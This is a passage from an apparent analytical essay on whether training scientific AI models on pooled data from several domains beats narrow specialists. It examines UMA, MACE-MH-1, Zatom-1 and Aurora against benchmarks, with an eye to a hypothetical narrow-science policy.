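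This looks like real positive transfer, and it occurs where Baxter's theory suggests it should. The dataset of molecular crystals is the smallest of the five and covers only 12 elements. Wood and his colleagues think the other data, such as the molecules in OMol25, supplied what it lacked. If so, the gain depends on training on molecules and molecular crystals together, but may not depend on including metals or catalysts. A regulator who counted organic molecules and their crystals as one domain might therefore preserve the whole gain.

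### Why the large specialists overfitted

At the large size, pooling seems to help more generally. The team compared UMA-L, which has 700 million parameters and no experts, with specialists of the same design and size during the first stage of training. UMA-L had lower errors in every case except forces on molecules, where both errors were already small. Unlike UMA-L, the specialists often overfitted on forces, meaning they kept improving on their training data while getting worse on new structures.

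Stopping the specialists' training before they began to get worse would remove only the part of the gap that opened afterwards. The size of any earlier gap is hard to judge because the team published these results only as curves relative to the specialists' performance.

The bigger problem is that matching the models on size put the specialists at a disadvantage. The team chose 700 million parameters because that suited the whole pool of data. The materials dataset has many structures, but they are small, so it holds only about 2 billion of the pool's 32 billion atoms (calculated from the table above). A network that large can memorise a dataset that small. A materials specialist would do better with fewer parameters. eSEN, an earlier Meta model whose design UMA builds on, has 30 million. When trained only on OMat24, it has an error of 16.2 meV per atom on a standard set of unfamiliar crystals,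 compared with 17.6 for UMA-L. UMA-L is more accurate on test sets drawn from OMat24 itself, but only by about 1 meV.

Comparing a specialist and a pooled model of the same size can mislead if that size favours one of them. The accuracy lost by keeping scientific AI narrow is the difference between the best model of each kind, and the best specialist is probably smaller than the best pooled model.

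More data from the same domain would also reduce overfitting, but it would require new DFT calculations, whereas pooling reuses existing ones from other fields. Even so, a small amount of well-chosen new data can greatly improve accuracy. Despite training on half a billion structures from five fields, early versions of UMA were bad at one of the simplest problems in chemistry, predicting the energy of two atoms at various distances. The team then trained two versions of a later model that differed only in whether their training data included examples of such pairs. Under the molecules setting, the examples cut the error from 2,430 meV to 61 meV.

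Model size matters more than breadth of training in at least one task that drug designers care about, predicting how strongly a small molecule interacts with a protein. UMA-S had an error of 150 meV and the specialist of the same size had 154 meV, so pooling data across domains gained almost nothing. The larger UMA-M had an error of 90 meV. A larger specialist might also have achieved much of that reduction before it began to overfit, but the team reported no medium-sized specialist on this test.

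### How the errors compare with what chemists need

Unusually, Wood and his colleagues list roughly how accurate a prediction must be to be useful in practice. The table compares these targets with the results of the updated UMA-M and the best published specialist, all in meV.

| Prediction | UMA-M | Best specialist | Practical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inorganic crystals, energy per atom | 18.2 | 14.9 | 10–20 |
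| Alloys of up to six metals, energy per atom | 21.9 | 20.0 | 10–20 |
| Molecules of unfamiliar composition, energy per atom | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1–3 |
| Molecular crystals, energy per atom | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1–3 |
| Adsorption on catalysts | 31.8 | 149.1 | 100 |
| Adsorption in unfamiliar metal-organic frameworks | 294.1 | 316.0 | 100 |

(Adsorption energy is the change in energy when a molecule attaches to a surface.)

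In most rows, choosing a broad or narrow model doesn't change whether the prediction is usable. For inorganic crystals, the specialist is more accurate, but both models are within the target range. For alloys, the specialist is on the edge of the range and UMA-M is just outside it, but UMA-S-1.2, a small model from 2026, has a lower error than both, at 17.2. For metal-organic frameworks, the pooled model has a slightly smaller error, but both errors are about three times the target. On frameworks more like those in the training data, the specialist's error was 145 and the original UMA-M's was 167, and both errors still miss the target.

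On molecules, UMA-M has a lower error per atom than the specialist model, 0.74 against 1.35, according to an appendix to the UMA paper. The paper's main table lists 59.9 for UMA-M and 1.35 for the specialist, but the first figure is for the energy of a whole molecule and the second is per atom. The two figures for UMA-M imply molecules of around 80 atoms, which is plausible for this dataset.

Whether the models meet the accuracy target also depends on the unit. Both meet the per-atom target of 1 to 3 meV, but UMA-M misses the whole-molecule target of 43 meV. The specialist would miss it by more, with an error of very roughly 110 meV if its molecules also have about 80 atoms. Much of UMA-M's lead probably comes from its size, because the specialist is a small model. The comparable small version of UMA has an error of 0.95 meV per atom on this test. On a second molecular test, the two small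 models are about level, with the specialist at 0.83 and UMA at 0.84.

Adsorption on catalysts is the only row in which the pooled model meets the target by a wide margin and the specialist clearly fails. Taken at face value, this result would be the best argument in chemistry against a narrow-science policy.

### Where the gain in catalysis came from

Chemists define the adsorption energy by subtraction:

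adsorption energy = energy of the molecule on the surface − energy of the clean surface − energy of the free molecule.

The older specialist models predicted this difference directly, using only the structure of the molecule on the surface. UMA also uses the structure of the clean surface. It predicts the total energy of each structure, then subtracts the energy of the clean surface from that of the combined structure to get the same difference.

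*Investigating the error imbalance of large-scale machine learning potentials in catalysis* (Abdelmaqsoud, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) described a flaw in direct prediction before UMA existed. Sometimes the arriving molecule makes the atoms of the surface rearrange. The surface then no longer matches the clean surface in the formula, so the "adsorption energy" in the training data also includes the energy of the rearrangement. A model given only the combined structure can't work out how much of the energy comes from the rearrangement. When the researchers removed these cases from the test data, without any retraining, the errors of existing models fell by about 35%.

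If the same percentage reduction applied to the specialist, its error would fall from 149 meV to about 97 meV, just inside the target. The test sets differ, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the flawed definition could account for somewhat under half of the gap.

Switching to total energies can't fully explain UMA's gain, because others had tried it with less success. *The Open Catalyst 2022 (OC22) Dataset and Challenges for Oxide Electrocatalysts* (2022) reported larger adsorption errors from total-energy models than from direct prediction. Abdelmaqsoud and his colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate, which they attributed to similar errors cancelling when one predicted total energy is subtracted from another. One difference is that their total-energy model had learned raw DFT energies, whereas the UMA team first subtracted a reference energy for each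 element, which puts the numbers on a similar scale. The team also trained on 14 million clean surfaces that earlier models had left out, and on 22 million new structures with several molecules on the surface at once. A model trained only for catalysis could have used all of these methods and data.

Forces give a better test of whether training on other domains helped. Subtracting the energies of the clean surface and the free molecule doesn't affect the forces, because those energies don't change as the atoms of the combined structure move. UMA's forces are less accurate than those of the best specialist, which has an error of 11.6 meV per ångström, against 15.5 for UMA-M. Even UMA-L, with 700 million parameters, has an error of 12.2. If training on molecules and metals had improved UMA's predictions for catalyst surfaces, its forces should have been more accurate as well.

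Most of the raw gap in adsorption energy therefore probably doesn't come from transfer. A model trained on total energies from the catalysis data alone, with the same clean surfaces and architecture, would settle the question, but Wood and his colleagues don't report adsorption errors for one.

The paper also reports a more practical test, in which the model has to find the position where a molecule binds most strongly. UMA-M succeeds in 72% of cases, compared with 61% for the best earlier specialist model. A chemist screening catalysts would notice that improvement. But success requires predicting an energy within 100 meV of the DFT value, so the same change of definition may explain part of the improvement.

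### What outside tests show

Peuch and his colleagues, working independently of Meta, tested the models on surfaces, adsorption and reactions in catalysis, and averaged the errors as a percentage of the DFT values. A version of eSEN trained only on inorganic materials had the lowest average error, 7.8%. Two pooled models came next, SevenNet-Omni with 8.5% and MACE-MH-1 with 11.6%. UMA was not in the top three, though Peuch and his colleagues mention it as another pooled model that did well.

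This result is striking because the winner had no training data on molecules attached to surfaces. However, the test is somewhat unfair to UMA. The reference calculations all use PBE, so the testers had to run UMA on its materials setting instead of the one trained on 229 million catalysis structures.

Accuracy also varies a lot between specialists. PET-OAM-XL, a model from the Swiss university EPFL, was trained on the same materials datasets as the winning version of eSEN. It was among the most accurate on the energies of bare surfaces, but its average error on one set of adsorption energies was 84%. The difference between these two narrow models is far larger than the difference between the best narrow model and the best pooled one, so a user has more to gain from a good design than from broad training.

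The main public comparison of potentials for inorganic crystals is the Matbench Discovery leaderboard. Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built it to test models for screening, where a model filters a large number of candidates and DFT then checks the ones that pass. Half of the overall score is for sorting stable crystals from unstable ones, and the rest is for predicting how crystals conduct heat and where their atoms settle.

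Specialist models lead the ranking. In the version whose newest entries date from 31 October 2026, DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, which was trained on inorganic crystals, is first with a score of 0.913 out of 1. SevenNet-Omni is sixteenth with 0.873. The order changes quickly. EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026) announced in February that PET-OAM-XL had taken first place, and it is now eighth. SevenNet-Omni's age may explain some of its deficit, since it dates from January, but eSEN is ten months older and ranks higher.

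The gap is small in practice. About 93 of every 100 crystals that the leading model marks as stable are stable according to DFT, compared with 91 for SevenNet-Omni. A laboratory using SevenNet-Omni, the pooled model, would waste two more DFT calculations in every hundred.

UMA isn't on the list. In 2025 UMA-M had the best score to date for sorting crystals, 0.929 compared with eSEN's 0.925. The current leader has 0.935. Combining the published results for UMA-S-1.2 in the leaderboard's proportions gives an overall score of about 0.89, which would put it around ninth. This estimate scales the two smaller components in the way that reproduces other models' listed scores. It is much faster than eSEN, simulating 1,000 atoms at 24 steps per second on one chip compared with 1.7, although a specialist with merged experts could presumably be fast as well.

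To get these scores, the team had to fine-tune UMA on two datasets of inorganic crystals, because the leaderboard uses slightly different DFT settings from UMA's training data. The model that set the record in 2025 was therefore a materials model built from a broad base. It would have been allowed under a rule that only finished models must be narrow, but not under a ban on all pooled training. Specialist models now lead, so even that ban would not change the top of the leaderboard, though a pooled base combined with one of the newest designs might do better still.

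## A materials model that learned from molecules

Developers can also train a pooled model on one domain first and add others later. MACE-MH-1, from a group centred on the University of Cambridge, began as a model of inorganic crystals alone. Its developers tested both that version and the final one, so we can see how the predictions for crystals changed after they also trained it on molecules.

In *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they wanted one model for problems that span several kinds of chemistry, such as catalysis and crystal growth. UMA users have to pick a setting, which is awkward when a simulation contains both a molecule and a metal. MACE-MH-1 is meant to handle both with its main setting, which imitates PBE, the usual version of DFT for materials.

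### Heads and replay

The first stage of training used 100 million inorganic crystal structures. The second used about 2 million structures of molecules, 2 million of molecules on catalyst surfaces, 1.9 million more inorganic crystals, and 10 million of the crystals from the first stage.

These datasets come from different versions of DFT, so the model has a separate output, called a *head*, for each. It predicts an energy in three steps:

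1. The shared part of the network, which holds most of the weights, turns each atom's surroundings into a list of numbers.
2. The chosen head, a small network with its own weights, turns each list into an energy.
3. The head adds a constant for each atom, which depends on the element and the version of DFT, and the model sums over all the atoms.

In simplified form,

E = Σ_i [R(h_i) + c_i],

where *h_i* is the list for atom *i*, *R* is the head and *c_i* is the constant. Only *R* and *c_i* differ between heads.

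Training on a molecular example adjusts the molecular head and the shared part of the model. The materials head stays the same, but the lists of numbers it receives from the shared part change, so training on molecules can improve or worsen the predictions for crystals.

The damage can be severe. A network that trains only on new data may lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Replay* guards against this by mixing old examples in with the new ones throughout the second stage. Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce as

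total loss = loss on new data (shared part, new head) + loss on old data (shared part, old head).

Training tends to avoid changes to the shared part of the model that worsen predictions for crystals more than they improve those for molecules, because such changes raise the total error. Tompa and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods and found that only replay consistently preserved accuracy outside the new data.

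### Much better at molecules

The second stage greatly improved the model's predictions for molecules. The table gives average errors. The first three columns are for models imitating PBE, and the last is for MACE-OMOL, a specialist trained only on molecules using a more accurate version of DFT.

| Test | Crystals only | MACE-MH-1, materials head | UMA-M, materials setting | Molecules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
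| Strained drug-like molecules (kcal/mol) | 10.39 | 4.80 | 5.04 | 0.83 |
| General molecular chemistry (kcal/mol) | 24.90 | 11.23 | 52.89 | 4.65 |
| Protein fragments (kcal/mol) | 0.839 | 0.626 | 12.057 | 0.334 |
| Adsorption on metals (eV) | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.097 | – |

(One kcal/mol is about 43 meV per molecule.)

The materials head has little room left to improve on the first two tests. PBE itself has errors of 4.91 and 10.58 on them, because they compare predictions with results from more accurate methods. The additional training didn't slow the model down, and it simulates 1,000 atoms at 43 steps per second, the same as the crystal-only version.

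But this is a gain in *breadth*, since the model now covers more kinds of chemistry. A narrow-science policy would still let a developer offer one model for crystals and another for molecules, and the molecular specialist in the table is more accurate on every molecular test. On strained molecules, the specialist meets the 43 meV (about 1 kcal/mol) target that Wood and colleagues use for whole molecules, while MACE-MH-1's materials head misses it by a wide margin. Even the molecular head has an error of 1.30 kcal/mol, slightly above the target, though it was trained on only 1% of the specialist's dataset.

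Batatia and colleagues also compare the materials head with an older specialist, MACE-OFF23, which has an error of 16.46 on general molecular chemistry. The specialist is better in three of the test's five categories but does badly on reaction barriers, with an error of 22.52 against the materials head's 9.58. Its training data explain the poor result on barriers fairly well. According to *MACE-OFF* (2023), most of its structures came from simulations of molecules moving at 300 or 500 kelvin, which would rarely include a reaction. MACE-MH-1 also learned from 300,000 structures of reaction intermediates and transition states, a dataset that a molecular specialist could use too.

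The improvement on surfaces has a similarly direct explanation, since the second stage included 2 million surface structures. On a separate test covering metals, salts and porous materials, the error fell from 0.140 to 0.095 eV, which crosses the 100 meV target for adsorption from Wood and colleagues' list. (The paper describes this as a 68% improvement, but the error fell by 32%, to 68% of its previous value.)

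### About the same at crystals

Breadth matters to someone who needs one model for everything. A developer confined to materials needs to know whether molecules made the model better at *crystals*. Batatia and colleagues claim only that the second stage did not degrade accuracy on materials, and their results roughly support this:

| Average error | Crystals only | MACE-MH-1 | UMA-M | Orb-v3, another crystal specialist |
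|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compression (GPa) | 11.50 | 12.49 | 13.60 | 7.18 |
| Resistance to shearing (GPa) | 8.09 | 7.95 | 9.65 | 8.03 |
| Thermal conductivity (W/mK) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Highest vibration frequency (K) | 13 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

(The errors for thermal conductivity are root-mean-square errors, which give large mistakes more weight.)

MACE-MH-1 is slightly worse than its crystal-only version on two of these measures and slightly better on the other two. These differences are small compared with the differences between model designs. Orb-v3, which was also trained only on inorganic crystals, has by far the lowest error for compression, so a developer who only needs a materials model would improve more on that measure by copying Orb-v3's design than by adding molecules to the training data.

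Two numbers in the paper's main table that suggest a larger improvement for crystals probably aren't comparable. They put the error across all vibration frequencies at 8 K before the second stage and 5 K after it. The main table is supposed to give average errors, while an appendix gives root-mean-square errors. The root-mean-square error is higher for every model in both tables except the crystal-only version, which is listed at 8 K in both. By the appendix's measure, the error fell from 8 K to 7 K.

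We can't tell from this experiment how much the molecules contributed to any of these changes, because no run leaves out only the molecules. The paper describes one comparison as an ablation, a test that changes one ingredient at a time, but the models compared are an older crystal model, the newer crystal model and the final multi-head model. Besides molecules, the second stage added surfaces, two more crystal datasets and 20 further passes through the data. A fair control would repeat that stage without the molecular datasets.

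Without that control, the small losses are as hard to interpret as the small gains. Tompa and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later found that replay requires a low learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), around 0.0001. Higher rates made the model worse on both old and new data. MACE-MH-1's second stage used 0.001, about ten times higher. The best rate may differ because Tompa and colleagues used different datasets, but too high a rate could have hidden some positive transfer in MACE-MH-1.

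A comparison in an appendix weakly suggests that gains in accuracy on molecules can also come with losses on crystals. It tests MACE-MH-1 against an earlier multi-head model, using heads trained to reproduce r²SCAN, another version of DFT. The error on strained molecules fell from 5.28 to 1.59 kcal/mol, while the error on crystal compression rose from 12.10 to 20.19 GPa. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the paper doesn't explain how the two models' training differed, and most of the reference values for crystals come from PBE rather than r²SCAN.

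Among crystalline materials, the clearest gains are for ice and organic crystals. The error fell from 145 to 11 meV for different forms of ice and from 19.6 to 15.8 kJ/mol for 23 organic crystals. Batatia and colleagues credit the molecular data, which is plausible because these crystals consist of molecules. But an older MACE model, trained only on one of the crystal datasets added in the second stage, has errors of 60 meV and 17.4 kJ/mol. That dataset, which includes some molecular components, could account for part of both gains.

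### Does UMA's design share less?

Batatia and colleagues argue that UMA transfers less between domains because of its architecture. UMA's dataset setting affects most layers of the network, so the model can treat each domain almost separately. In MACE-MH-1, the domains share everything except the heads.

Their evidence comes from testing models outside the domain they were trained or set up for. With its materials setting, UMA-M has an error of 52.89 kcal/mol on general molecular chemistry, more than twice that of the MACE model that had never trained on molecular datasets. In the reverse test, MACE-MH-1's molecular head has an error of 49 K on the highest vibration frequency of crystals, compared with 155 K for UMA-S with its molecular setting. This agrees with Chorna and colleagues' finding that UMA's internal descriptions of atoms differ greatly between datasets.

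Part of UMA's trouble may come from a failure to treat distant atoms as independent, which would be a separate problem from transfer. Two metal slabs 100 ångströms apart should have the same total energy as the two slabs calculated separately, but UMA-M's results differ by about 1,400 meV. Batatia and colleagues suspect this happens because the network takes account of all the elements present, however far apart they are. The same flaw could distort the binding energy of two molecules, which researchers calculate by subtracting the energies of the separate molecules from that of the pair. UMA-M does worst on this kind of test, with an error of 138 kcal/mol.

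Users can instead choose UMA's molecular setting, which gives UMA-S an error of 4.22 on general molecular chemistry. That is half the error of MACE-MH-1's molecular head, although UMA was trained on far more molecular data. A model with low transfer between settings can still be accurate when the user chooses the right one. UMA has no consistent lead over MACE-OMOL, which was trained on the same large molecular dataset without any crystals. UMA-S is slightly more accurate on general chemistry but less accurate on strained molecules and protein fragments.

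The two designs suggest that transfer depends on architecture as well as on the range of data, so we can't conclude from UMA alone that pooling helps little. But more sharing hasn't made MACE-MH-1 clearly better than UMA at crystals. Its errors are lower for compression and shearing but higher for thermal conductivity and the highest vibration frequency.

### Zatom-1 and the cleaner comparison

*ZATOM-1* (Morehead, Cretu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing the missing control. The team first trained a network to generate molecules and crystals from random noise, then froze it and trained additional layers to predict properties. They compared versions of the same size, some trained on a single domain and others on both 130,000 small molecules and 45,231 inorganic crystals.

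Adding crystals modestly but clearly improved predictions for eight of the twelve molecular properties. The error in the gap between the highest filled and lowest empty electron levels fell from 49.5 to 46.2 meV, and the error in the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly charge is spread, fell from 0.100 to 0.090 debye. Predictions for the other four properties, all measures of a molecule's total energy, stayed about the same or got slightly worse. For example, the error in energy at absolute zero rose from 22.6 to 23.3 meV.

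This looks like positive transfer, but the pooled model is still much less accurate than specialist models. EquiformerV2, tuned and trained separately for each property, has errors of 29 meV for the gap, 0.010 debye for the dipole moment and about 6 meV for the energy. The specialists' greater accuracy doesn't show that pooling hurts, because Morehead and colleagues did far less tuning and their model predicts all the properties together. But a user who wants the most accurate prediction would still choose a specialist.

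The results for generating crystals bear more directly on a materials-only rule. Each model produced 2,500 crystals:

| Result | Trained on crystals | Trained on crystals and molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 73.2% | 88.5% |
| Stable or nearly stable | 32.7% | 51.8% |
| Not already known | 21.0% | 8.1% |
| Nearly stable, distinct and new | 5 crystals | 9 crystals |

The first two rows are the best evidence in these chemistry studies that training on molecules can help a model with inorganic crystals. The third row makes me doubt how useful that help is. Known crystals tend to be valid and stable, so a model can score well on both measures by reproducing them. The last row matters most to someone looking for new materials, and the difference there between 5 and 9 could easily be chance.

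The training recipe made a much bigger difference. When Morehead and colleagues trained the pooled model with a stronger penalty on large weights and stopped a fifth of the way through, it produced 542 crystals that were nearly stable, distinct and new. After a further step that moves the atoms to lower-energy positions, 48.9% of its crystals met all three conditions, against 22.6% for Crystalite, the best specialist in the comparison. But the paper's main results don't include a crystal-only version trained with the new recipe, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain if a specialist were trained the same way.

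Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) also report in *UniGenX* that one model trained on crystals and molecules beat earlier specialist models on most measures. They didn't compare it with a single-domain version of the same size, so the improvement could come from transfer between domains, a better design, or both.

### More chemistry doesn't always help with new chemistry

Pooling might still help with substances unlike anything in the training data. *Beyond the Training Domain* (Darouich, Toney and colleagues, 2026) tested this for models that predict *transition states*, the arrangements of atoms at the energy peak of a reaction. The height of that peak largely determines how fast the reaction goes.

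The work started with React-OT, a model trained on reactions containing only hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. It did badly with unfamiliar elements, even when the reaction barely changed. In one set of closely matched reactions, replacing a single atom raised the typical error in atomic positions from 0.04 to 0.18 ångströms. The model tended to place silicon too close to carbon, as if the silicon were another carbon atom.

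The researchers then fine-tuned the model on thousands of reactions with more elements, including ten metals, and tested it on chemistry that was new again. The typical errors, in ångströms, were:

| Unfamiliar reactions | Original model | After broader training |
|---|---|---|
| Organic reactions with new substitutions | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| A rhodium catalyst | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| A platinum catalyst | 0.33 | 0.30 |

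Broader training made two of the three worse. For rhodium, it reduced the error for the atoms around the metal from 0.20 to 0.17, but the model's predictions were still poor for phosphorus elsewhere in the catalyst.

Data from the target chemistry worked better. Darouich and colleagues took stable shapes of the new molecules, which are much easier to calculate than transition states, and arranged them into imitation reactions for pretraining. On reactions involving metals, this cut the typical error from 0.39 to 0.19. A specialist in those reactions could do the same without data from any other field. The study covers only different branches of chemistry and one kind of prediction, so it doesn't show that pooling fails in general, but it is a good reason not to assume that a broader model will do better on unfamiliar cases.

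### What a materials-only developer would have lost

MACE-MH-1 would have lost almost no accuracy on the properties of inorganic crystals if its training had stopped after the first stage. Its error would have been about 1 GPa lower for resistance to compression and 0.14 GPa higher for resistance to shearing. It would still have been less accurate than Orb-v3 on both. Zatom-1's results suggest that training on molecules might help more when there are few crystals to learn from, though its gain in new materials is too small to be sure of.

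The loss of accuracy on surfaces depends on how a regulator defines "materials". If the definition includes molecules attached to a surface, the developer could add the same 2 million surface structures and perhaps keep most of the improvement. Otherwise, the developer might lose a useful tool for catalysis, although a crystal-only model beat MACE-MH-1 in Peuch and colleagues' catalysis tests.

A crystal-only model can also be a good starting point for work on molecules, if the rule permits fine-tuning across domains. Tompa and colleagues fine-tuned two models on just 60 structures from a simple organic reaction, leaving out the transition state. The newer model, which was originally trained on no molecules, accurately reproduced the height of the energy barrier. The older one was originally trained on a few molecules but far fewer crystals, and its predictions were erratic.

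## Weather models that share a first round of training

MACE-MH-1 had plenty of crystal data before its developers added molecular data, so it had little to gain on crystals from a second domain. But forecasters have only a few years of good data on air pollution and ocean waves, and Baxter's theory predicts the largest gains where data is scarce.

Microsoft's Aurora is a good test. Its developers trained a network on weather data, then fine-tuned separate copies for air pollution, ocean waves and high-resolution weather. The copies share only the first round of training, and each has one main job.

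### From weather to pollution and waves

Weather services have traditionally solved the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading global system of this kind. Aurora instead learns from examples how the atmosphere changes. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, and predicts the weather six hours ahead:

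next state = Φ(previous state, current state),

where Φ is the network. For a ten-day forecast, the software feeds the predictions back in and repeats this step 40 times.

Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, describe three stages of training. (*Nature* published the work in May 2025.)

1. **Pretraining.** The network learned to predict the next step from over a million hours of data, including reconstructions of past weather, archived forecasts and climate simulations. This took 32 A100 chips about two and a half weeks.
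2. **Fine-tuning.** For each job, the team copied the network, added any new quantities, such as nitrogen dioxide or wave height, and adjusted all the weights on data for that job.
3. **Training for long forecasts.** The team then trained a small set of extra weights while the model worked from its own earlier predictions, so that it learned to cope with its own errors.

Adding a quantity is fairly easy because each one has its own small set of weights where data enters and leaves the network. The middle of the network, which holds most of the 1.3 billion parameters, uses a shared description of the atmosphere. Wind carries pollution and raises waves, so a network already trained to predict how air moves has less to learn about both.

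Aurora also forecasts the tracks of tropical cyclones, though it was not trained on cyclone tracks. Bodnar and colleagues took a version fine-tuned for ordinary weather and added a simple program that follows the point of lowest pressure. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* explains why this can work: large-scale winds mainly determine where a cyclone goes. A cyclone's strength is thought to depend more on fine detail near its core. Bodnar and colleagues compared only tracks, not strength, with the official forecasts.

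### How Aurora compares with the operational systems

The table compares Aurora with the systems forecasters already used. A "target" is one quantity at one height and one forecast length, and a "snapshot" is the state of the atmosphere or ocean at one moment.

| Job | Snapshots for fine-tuning | Result against the existing system | Average gain over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days | 3,410 recent, 55,520 older and coarser | As good or better on 74% of targets | 54% |
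| Ocean waves, 10 days | 8,770 | As good or better on 86% of targets | Not reported |
| Cyclone tracks, 5 days | 8,770 (ordinary weather) | Error 6% lower at one day, 20–25% lower at two to five days | Not reported |
| Weather on a 0.1° grid, 10 days | 10,230 | Better on 92% of targets, with errors up to 24% lower | 25% |

(A 0.1° grid has points about 11 kilometres apart. The cyclone figures are for the North Atlantic and East Pacific.)

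For pollution and waves, Bodnar and colleagues report how often Aurora has lower error than the system it is compared with, but not how much it reduces error on average. On pollution, Aurora does better than the European system, CAMS, on 74% of targets. Where it does worse, the gap is usually small, since its error is at most 20% above that of CAMS on 95% of targets. The comparison may also favour CAMS slightly, because the "true" pollution levels come partly from CAMS's own forecasts.

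A model with lower average error doesn't always give better warnings. When predicting whether fine particles would reach unhealthy levels, Aurora had 4% higher precision than CAMS but 8% lower recall, meaning it raised fewer false alarms and missed more unhealthy days. A health agency might therefore prefer CAMS, though Aurora is about 50,000 times faster.

The cyclone result is the most impressive. Human forecasters produce the official track forecasts after studying many models, and Aurora's were more accurate in every region tested. To avoid favouring Aurora, the team delayed its forecasts by six hours, so that the official forecasters could have had them in time, and kept the tracks on which their simple tracking program had failed.

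### How much pretraining contributed

To measure the effect of pretraining, the team trained the same network from scratch on the target data for two of the jobs. Pretraining reduced errors by an average of 54% for pollution and 25% for high-resolution weather. The gain was larger for pollution, which had a much smaller amount of recent data. Baxter's theory would suggest this result, but two jobs are too few to establish a pattern.

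These gains are large enough to matter in practice. If pretraining cuts the error by 54%, a model trained from scratch has about 2.2 times the error (1/(1 − 0.54)). Aurora roughly matches CAMS on most pollution targets, so without pretraining it would probably have had about twice the error of CAMS and been of little use to anyone who already had CAMS. For high-resolution weather, a model trained from scratch would have an error about a third larger than Aurora's. Aurora's lead over ECMWF's system is at most 24%, so it would lose most or all of that lead. These estimates are rough because they apply averages to targets that vary a lot.

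Neither figure cleanly measures transfer between domains, though. The 25% gain comes from pretraining a weather model on other weather data. The model trained from scratch had just seven years of high-resolution data, and a developer working only on weather could have added the decades of coarser records that Aurora used.

The 54% gain does show weather training helping with air chemistry, but the two models may not have had the same pollution data. Aurora was trained on the older pollution data and then on the recent data. Bodnar and colleagues say they trained the other model on the recent data but don't make clear whether it also had the older data. If it didn't, part of the gain came from the extra pollution data, which a pollution-only model could use too.

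### More varied data and larger networks

The team also varied the pretraining data while keeping the network and the number of training steps the same. They tested the resulting models on six-hour forecasts, without fine-tuning. The simplest version learned only from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the weather since 1979.

Adding two climate simulations to the training data reduced errors for almost every quantity except temperature near the ground. Adding forecasts and analyses from weather services reduced errors further. The largest gains were for extreme values near the surface, where errors fell by up to 35%. Bodnar and colleagues suggest that simulations expose the network to more rare events than the historical record contains.

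But negative transfer can occur within a single science. The largest mixture, which included every dataset the team had collected, did worse than the smaller mixtures and often worse than ERA5 alone. The team suspects that some of the extra data were too coarse or covered too little of the atmosphere, or that so much data needed longer training. Even the mixture they chose made humidity forecasts noticeably worse at some heights in one of the two tests.

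The version trained only on ERA5 may also have been at a disadvantage. Each training run used about 4.8 million snapshots, but ERA5 contains only about 368,000. That version would therefore have trained on each snapshot roughly 13 times and may have overfitted, as the large UMA specialists did.

All of these datasets describe weather. The experiments are good evidence for collecting varied data within a domain, which a narrow-science policy would normally allow, but they don't test the effect of adding a second domain.

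Size had a smaller effect. The team pretrained four networks, the largest about 11 times the size of the smallest, and estimated that a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the error by about 6% for the same computing time. They did not fine-tune these networks for pollution or waves, so we don't know whether a smaller base model would have been much less accurate on those tasks.

### Do weather specialists now lead?

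In 2024 Aurora also looked like the best model for ordinary weather. On a 0.25° grid, it matched or beat GraphCast, Google's weather-only model, on 94% of targets. This comparison does not control for Aurora's larger size (35 times as many parameters), additional data and different design. Aurora's longer forecasts were also smoother in some respects, which tends to lower average error because a smooth forecast is less likely to show a sharply defined storm in the wrong place. GraphCast's wind forecasts had lower error than Aurora's after day seven when compared with weather station measurements.

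Since then, the leading weather models have moved to *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that each show one way the weather could develop. The average of the set is usually the best single estimate, and the spread shows how uncertain it is. Aurora produces a single forecast, which beats the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble only up to about seven days ahead.

Newer specialist models beat that ensemble more broadly. ECMWF trained the original version of its own model, AIFS, on ERA5 and its operational analyses (*AIFS*, 2024). *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes a version that produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts. Its high-resolution version was more accurate than the physics-based ensemble for most surface quantities over 15 days.

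Google's WeatherNext 2 is probably stronger still. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), which introduces the model behind WeatherNext 2, reports that it improved on Google's previous ensemble model on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average. *WeatherNext 3* (September 2026) calls WeatherNext 2 the previous state of the art in medium-range ensemble forecasting, although this is Google's assessment of its own model. The paper tests WeatherNext 3 against WeatherNext 2, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the second version of the AIFS ensemble.

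*Learning to Advect* (2026) directly compares Aurora with a single member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble, measuring how well their forecasts correlate with the actual weather, where 1 is perfect. For one atmospheric quantity at the longest forecast length, Aurora scores 0.588 and the WeatherNext 2 member scores 0.501. This seems to favour Aurora, but a single member is supposed to contain random detail that the ensemble average removes.

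We can estimate how the average would do. Suppose the ensemble is large and well calibrated, so that the real weather looks like one more member of it. If the ensemble average has a correlation of *r* with the real weather, then

correlation of a single member = r².

A single member at 0.501 therefore implies an average at √0.501, or about 0.71, well above Aurora's 0.588. For a second quantity, the same calculation gives 0.57 for WeatherNext 2 and 0.45 for Aurora. Real ensembles aren't perfectly calibrated, but Google reports that this one is close.

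A specialist weather model most likely makes the most accurate medium-range forecasts, although the evidence is indirect. Aurora may trail for reasons other than its broad pretraining, since it is an older model and makes a single forecast. Bodnar and colleagues say they could easily extend it to produce an ensemble. *Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM)* (Ozdemir, 2026) presents a newer broad model that should be easier to adapt to a variety of tasks. For now, someone who only wants next week's weather doesn't seem to need a model that can also be trained to forecast pollution or waves.

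### Rules on training and rules on finished models

The effect of a narrow-science policy on Aurora depends mainly on which stage of development it covers.

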